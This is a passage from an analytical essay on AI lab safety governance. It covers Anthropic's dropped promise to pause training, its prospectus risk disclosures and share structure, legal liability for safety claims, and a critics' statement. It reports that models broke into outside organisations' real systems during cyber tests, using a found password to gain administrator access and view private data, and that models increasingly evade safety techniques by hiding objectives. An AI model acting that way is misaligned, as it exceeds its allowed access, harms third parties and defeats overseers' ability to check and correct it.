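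A useful dataset would list, for every major model, the day the lab finished the version it released, the days on which outside testers gained and lost access, and the dates of the launch and the safety report. The finish date matters because a lab that tests an early version and then trains it further may miss faults that the later training introduced. For agents, the dataset should also give the length of the longest test task. Robinson's 12 reports would be a good start if OpenAI published how many days its testers had for each.

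Even a clear fall in testing time wouldn't prove that competition caused it, because automated tests save time and a minor update needs less testing than a new model. The best evidence would be launch dates that moved. If a lab planned 30 days of testing but finished in 12 after a rival launched unexpectedly, the rival's launch would be the obvious explanation. If testing times stayed the same after such launches, the critics would be wrong about the cause.

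Labs would also have to record which launches they delayed or considered delaying. GPT-6.1 Astra is one well-publicised case in which the testers got their way. Its importance depends on how often OpenAI has refused its testers' requests for more time since 2025, and only OpenAI has that number.

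## Anthropic's safety promises and its prospectus

OpenAI's managers had no fixed rule for deciding whether to launch GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic used to have one for its own models, a promise made in September 2023 to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Eight months later it published its prospectus, so outsiders can now compare what it told the public about safety with what it told investors.

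### The promise to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause was part of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version defined levels of ability and the protections each one required. If Anthropic was about to reach a level before the protections were ready, it had to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

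Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24. It contains recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" for Anthropic, Risk Reports with a procedure for outside review, and an appendix on competitors. According to TIME, Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is a much weaker promise, because the people who decide whether those conditions hold would lose money from a delay, and in a close race they can honestly doubt that they are ahead.

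Anthropic defended narrowing its safety pledge mainly by pointing to its rivals. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes its warning that if one developer paused and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. This explanation fits either a fear of careless rivals or a fear of losing customers, since both would make a lab want to keep training.

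The argument depends on the assumption that a pause at Anthropic would do little to slow anyone else. That is plausible for a rival with its own chips and customers. But in Armstrong et al.'s race model, the leader has more time for safety when it has one fewer close competitor. A single company can also pause if it accepts the consequences. OpenAI stopped its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August and later said this had hurt its competitive position.

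Semafor also quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer toward the Sirens once he heard them. Flexibility lets a company respond to facts it didn't foresee, but also lets it change its mind just when it has the most to gain from doing so.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any lab's safety commitments worthless. Anthropic did announce the change openly, and it had revised the policy before. Still, it isn't known to have ever paused training under the old rule, so it dropped the promise before keeping it required much sacrifice.

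The new policy took effect on the day Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum about military use. This is probably a coincidence, since a long policy takes months to write and this one deals with different risks. Anthropic's decision six weeks later to hold back Mythos Preview, which its framework didn't require, is more informative. It is some evidence that managers can be cautious without a rule, although the shortage of chips may have meant that Anthropic gave up little by waiting.

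By late May, Anthropic had listed three more versions of the policy, as many revisions in three months as in the policy's first 20 months. Some may well be improvements, but frequent changes make it harder for outsiders to hold the company to any one version.

### Safety as a selling point and a risk

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents safety as both a reason to buy from the company and a possible cost to investors. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders call Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization". Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, notes that Anthropic emphasises safety to attract business customers, though they can't easily check how carefully it guards against a catastrophe.

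The risk factors, the part of a prospectus that lists what could go wrong, fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages. Anthropic writes there that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company share this concern. Nolan describes several more specific warnings. Claude models write a growing share of Anthropic's code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research or introduce faults into later models. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, which may make it harder for Anthropic to measure how well they are aligned. A catastrophe may also be too large for any single insurer to cover, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry.

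Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that one model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more login details, changed settings and viewed a person's private information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that breaks into another organisation's systems to finish a test is dangerous even if it has no other goal.

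Anthropic also warned investors that a serious accident with any lab's model could cause "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its business even if its own models had not caused the accident. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to want careless competitors regulated.

Anthropic tells investors on the cover of its prospectus that profit will not always come first. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will allow outside evaluators inside the company whether or not other labs do, but that a broader slowdown must cover the whole industry.

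Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors, and that the company expects to lose to rivals without it. In the amendment of November 2, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its framework's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Rijo explains that meeting this definition could trigger extra safety rules. So Anthropic expected AI to speed up its research only months after it dropped its general promise to pause.

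| Subject | What Anthropic told the public | What it told investors |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to humanity | Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25% | AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks |
| Its models' behaviour | Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model, with rare but concerning failures | Models are getting better at evading some safety techniques |
| Slowing down | It will not promise to pause whatever its rivals do | A broader slowdown must cover the industry |
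| Self-improving AI | It could escape human control | Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it |

The first three rows are broadly consistent. The last shows a real tension, but not necessarily a contradiction, because a company can believe that a technology is dangerous and still believe it has to build that technology first. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger, since it covers extinction briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. Mills calls the prospectus unusually candid. The risk section is extraordinary for a share offering but cautious compared with Amodei's own public estimates.

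### What a prospectus can prove

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the prospectus misstates something important to investors or misleads them by leaving something out. They don't have to show that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care.

Suppose a buyer pays $83 a share, and the price falls to $50 after news of a concealed accident comes out. The buyer could claim up to $33 a share, less any part of the fall that Anthropic proved had another cause. If the buyers of all 1.127 billion shares made the same claim, the total could reach about $37 billion.

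This makes Anthropic's account of the break-ins very credible. Anthropic had little reason to invent them and a strong reason to disclose them. The federal appeals court that covers California has also held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as merely possible after it has happened.

The same liability makes a general warning weak evidence, because a company that has warned of a danger is harder to sue if it occurs. Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta. But those of Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and has no similar threat to humanity to disclose, run to 50,400, so much of the length is probably legal habit.

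Statements of belief and intention are the hardest to challenge. When Anthropic writes that frontier labs "must invest in safety and alignment", a court could hardly find the sentence false. A company that sincerely states a plan and later abandons it usually hasn't made a false statement either. If the promise to pause had been in a 2025 prospectus, investors would probably have had no claim when Anthropic dropped it.

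Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, so even a truthful warning of catastrophe may not deter them from buying. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) values Anthropic at $1.5 trillion at its listing. If one of its models did $10 trillion of damage, shareholders would lose at most $1.5 trillion and other people would bear the rest.

### Who could enforce a safety promise

Anthropic argues in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that corporate law pushes directors toward shareholders' financial interests, and that this works badly when a company's products can harm people who never agreed to the risk. It therefore chose an unusual structure, becoming a public benefit corporation and giving control of most board seats to trustees with no financial stake in the company. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg,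 Elon Musk* that the company has five classes of stock and that the public can buy only one of them.

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| F | The seven founders | 50.1% of general shareholder votes, enough to elect the other three directors |
| A | The public and other investors | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Almost none |
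| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few limited matters |

Anthropic kept these terms in its last amendment before the sale. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust could at first elect only one of five directors, with the number rising to three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money.

The trustees choose their own successors. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reports one vacancy and names four trustees: Neil Shah, a global health expert; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good body for governing a company but not a specialist AI safety body.

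The trust's majority is also less secure than it looks, because one of its four directors holds a "designated" seat. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote. In a serious dispute, the trust and the founders could therefore each rely on three seats, and employees could decide who held the seventh. This fits Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

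Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives outsiders very little power. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit and purpose, and in a listed company they must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by a model could bring an ordinary lawsuit but couldn't enforce the company's stated purpose.

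Suppose Anthropic has a new model that would bring in $1 billion a month. Its safety staff want three more months of testing, which would cost $3 billion in revenue, but its chief executive wants to launch now.

Anthropic's executives might release a dangerous model without the board's approval. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, finds that the prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say on such a release. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told him he hadn't seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. If the board did vote, the trust's four directors could insist on a delay, but only if all four agreed. If one sided with the chief executive, the trust could try to replace that director, but the model would probably be on sale by then.

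If the dispute was over the designated seat, employees might decide it, and many of them own shares. The lost $3 billion is 0.2% of Anthropic's value, or $4,000 for an employee with $2 million of stock. But if investors took the delay as a sign that Anthropic was falling behind and the share price dropped 5%, the same employee would lose $100,000. That risk would give employees a financial reason to vote against safety, though many would still vote for it because they joined a company known for safety.

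Shareholders could easily object if the chief executive wants the delay. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience. Unhappy shareholders can sell, but they can't outvote the founders. They would probably lose in court too, because the law allows directors to give up profit for the company's stated purpose. Anthropic's structure therefore protects cautious managers much better than it stops reckless ones.

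OpenAI has a clearer rule on this point. Its nonprofit foundation appoints all the directors of its commercial company and can remove them. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

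A board's legal power can be weak in practice. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman. He returned within days after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. A later review found that the board had dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. But a board that stopped a valuable launch could face the same opposition, and at Anthropic the employees might have a formal vote.

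### How companies' promises score

Two studies from 2025 put Anthropic's record in context. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, examined 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the Biden administration, on matters such as testing models and protecting them from theft. The researchers scored each company's public disclosures using a detailed rubric based on the commitments.

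OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The scores measure whether outsiders could check that a company kept a promise, not whether it did. A company that scored zero on protecting its model weights may have excellent security and say nothing about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. Some of the companies also mostly build products on other firms' models, so parts of the commitments fit them poorly.

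In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' written policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and Anthropic scored highest. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

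The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Industries such as nuclear power had decades to develop their standards, and AI labs can't yet quantify many of their risks. The study also judged documents, so a company could score well with a policy it ignored. One of the most common gaps was the lack of clear thresholds for pausing development. The study came out before Anthropic revised its policy in February, which probably made the policy weaker on pausing and stronger on reporting.

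### Laws on misleading safety claims

GovAI notes that policies like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. These laws make it riskier for a company to misdescribe its safety work but leave it considerable freedom to change its promises.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they are following their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned in less than eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

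The California law also requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore legally drop its promise to pause by announcing and explaining the change. If it had kept the promise on its website but ignored it, it could have broken the law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also covers false statements by large developers. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

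The European Union's penalties are much larger. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models that give it incorrect or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter sales rate, 3% would be about $2 billion. Separate consumer laws cover misleading advertising.

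None of these laws would easily settle whether a company may call itself safe. A regulator can check whether a lab ran a test it claims to have run, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a lab is "responsible" or "safety-minded". Companies therefore face the least legal risk from their broadest claims, which may be the ones customers and investors remember best.

### "Not a safe AI company"

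On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. In it, they accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that led the campaign, called the signatories a "rare coalition" in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks, who write the center's newsletter, counted more than 1,000 signatories by November 24.

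The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Nate Soares, who runs an institute that warns about extinction from AI. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they also include Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. People with such different views are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should have done. Some also have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. The number of signatories shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but the accusations need separate evidence.

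Anthropic's prospectus is good evidence for the first accusation, since the company told investors both that AI might threaten humanity and that it needed self-improving AI to compete. Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but "quietly" is unfair because it published the new policy with its reasons. The statement also accuses Anthropic of lobbying for self-serving regulation, but a benefit to the company doesn't show that the rules are bad, and the same is true of the shared checks that OpenAI proposed.

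Anthropic had set out its defence before the statement appeared. In February it argued that if careful developers stopped, careless ones would set the pace. Its prospectus, as Ortutay describes it, presented the share sale as a step toward reducing the dangers of AI. If these arguments are right, Anthropic can build the technology it warns about and still be consistent with its mission, but a company that only wanted to beat its competitors could make the same arguments.

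Despite the statement, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion and its shares rose on the first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors were judging what Anthropic might earn, so their enthusiasm is poor evidence that the company is safe.

Much of the dispute depends on what "safe" means. Anthropic can cite its refusal of the Pentagon's terms and its framework's leading score as evidence that it is more careful than its rivals. But that score was 35%, and Anthropic has since removed the rule that would have made it stop.
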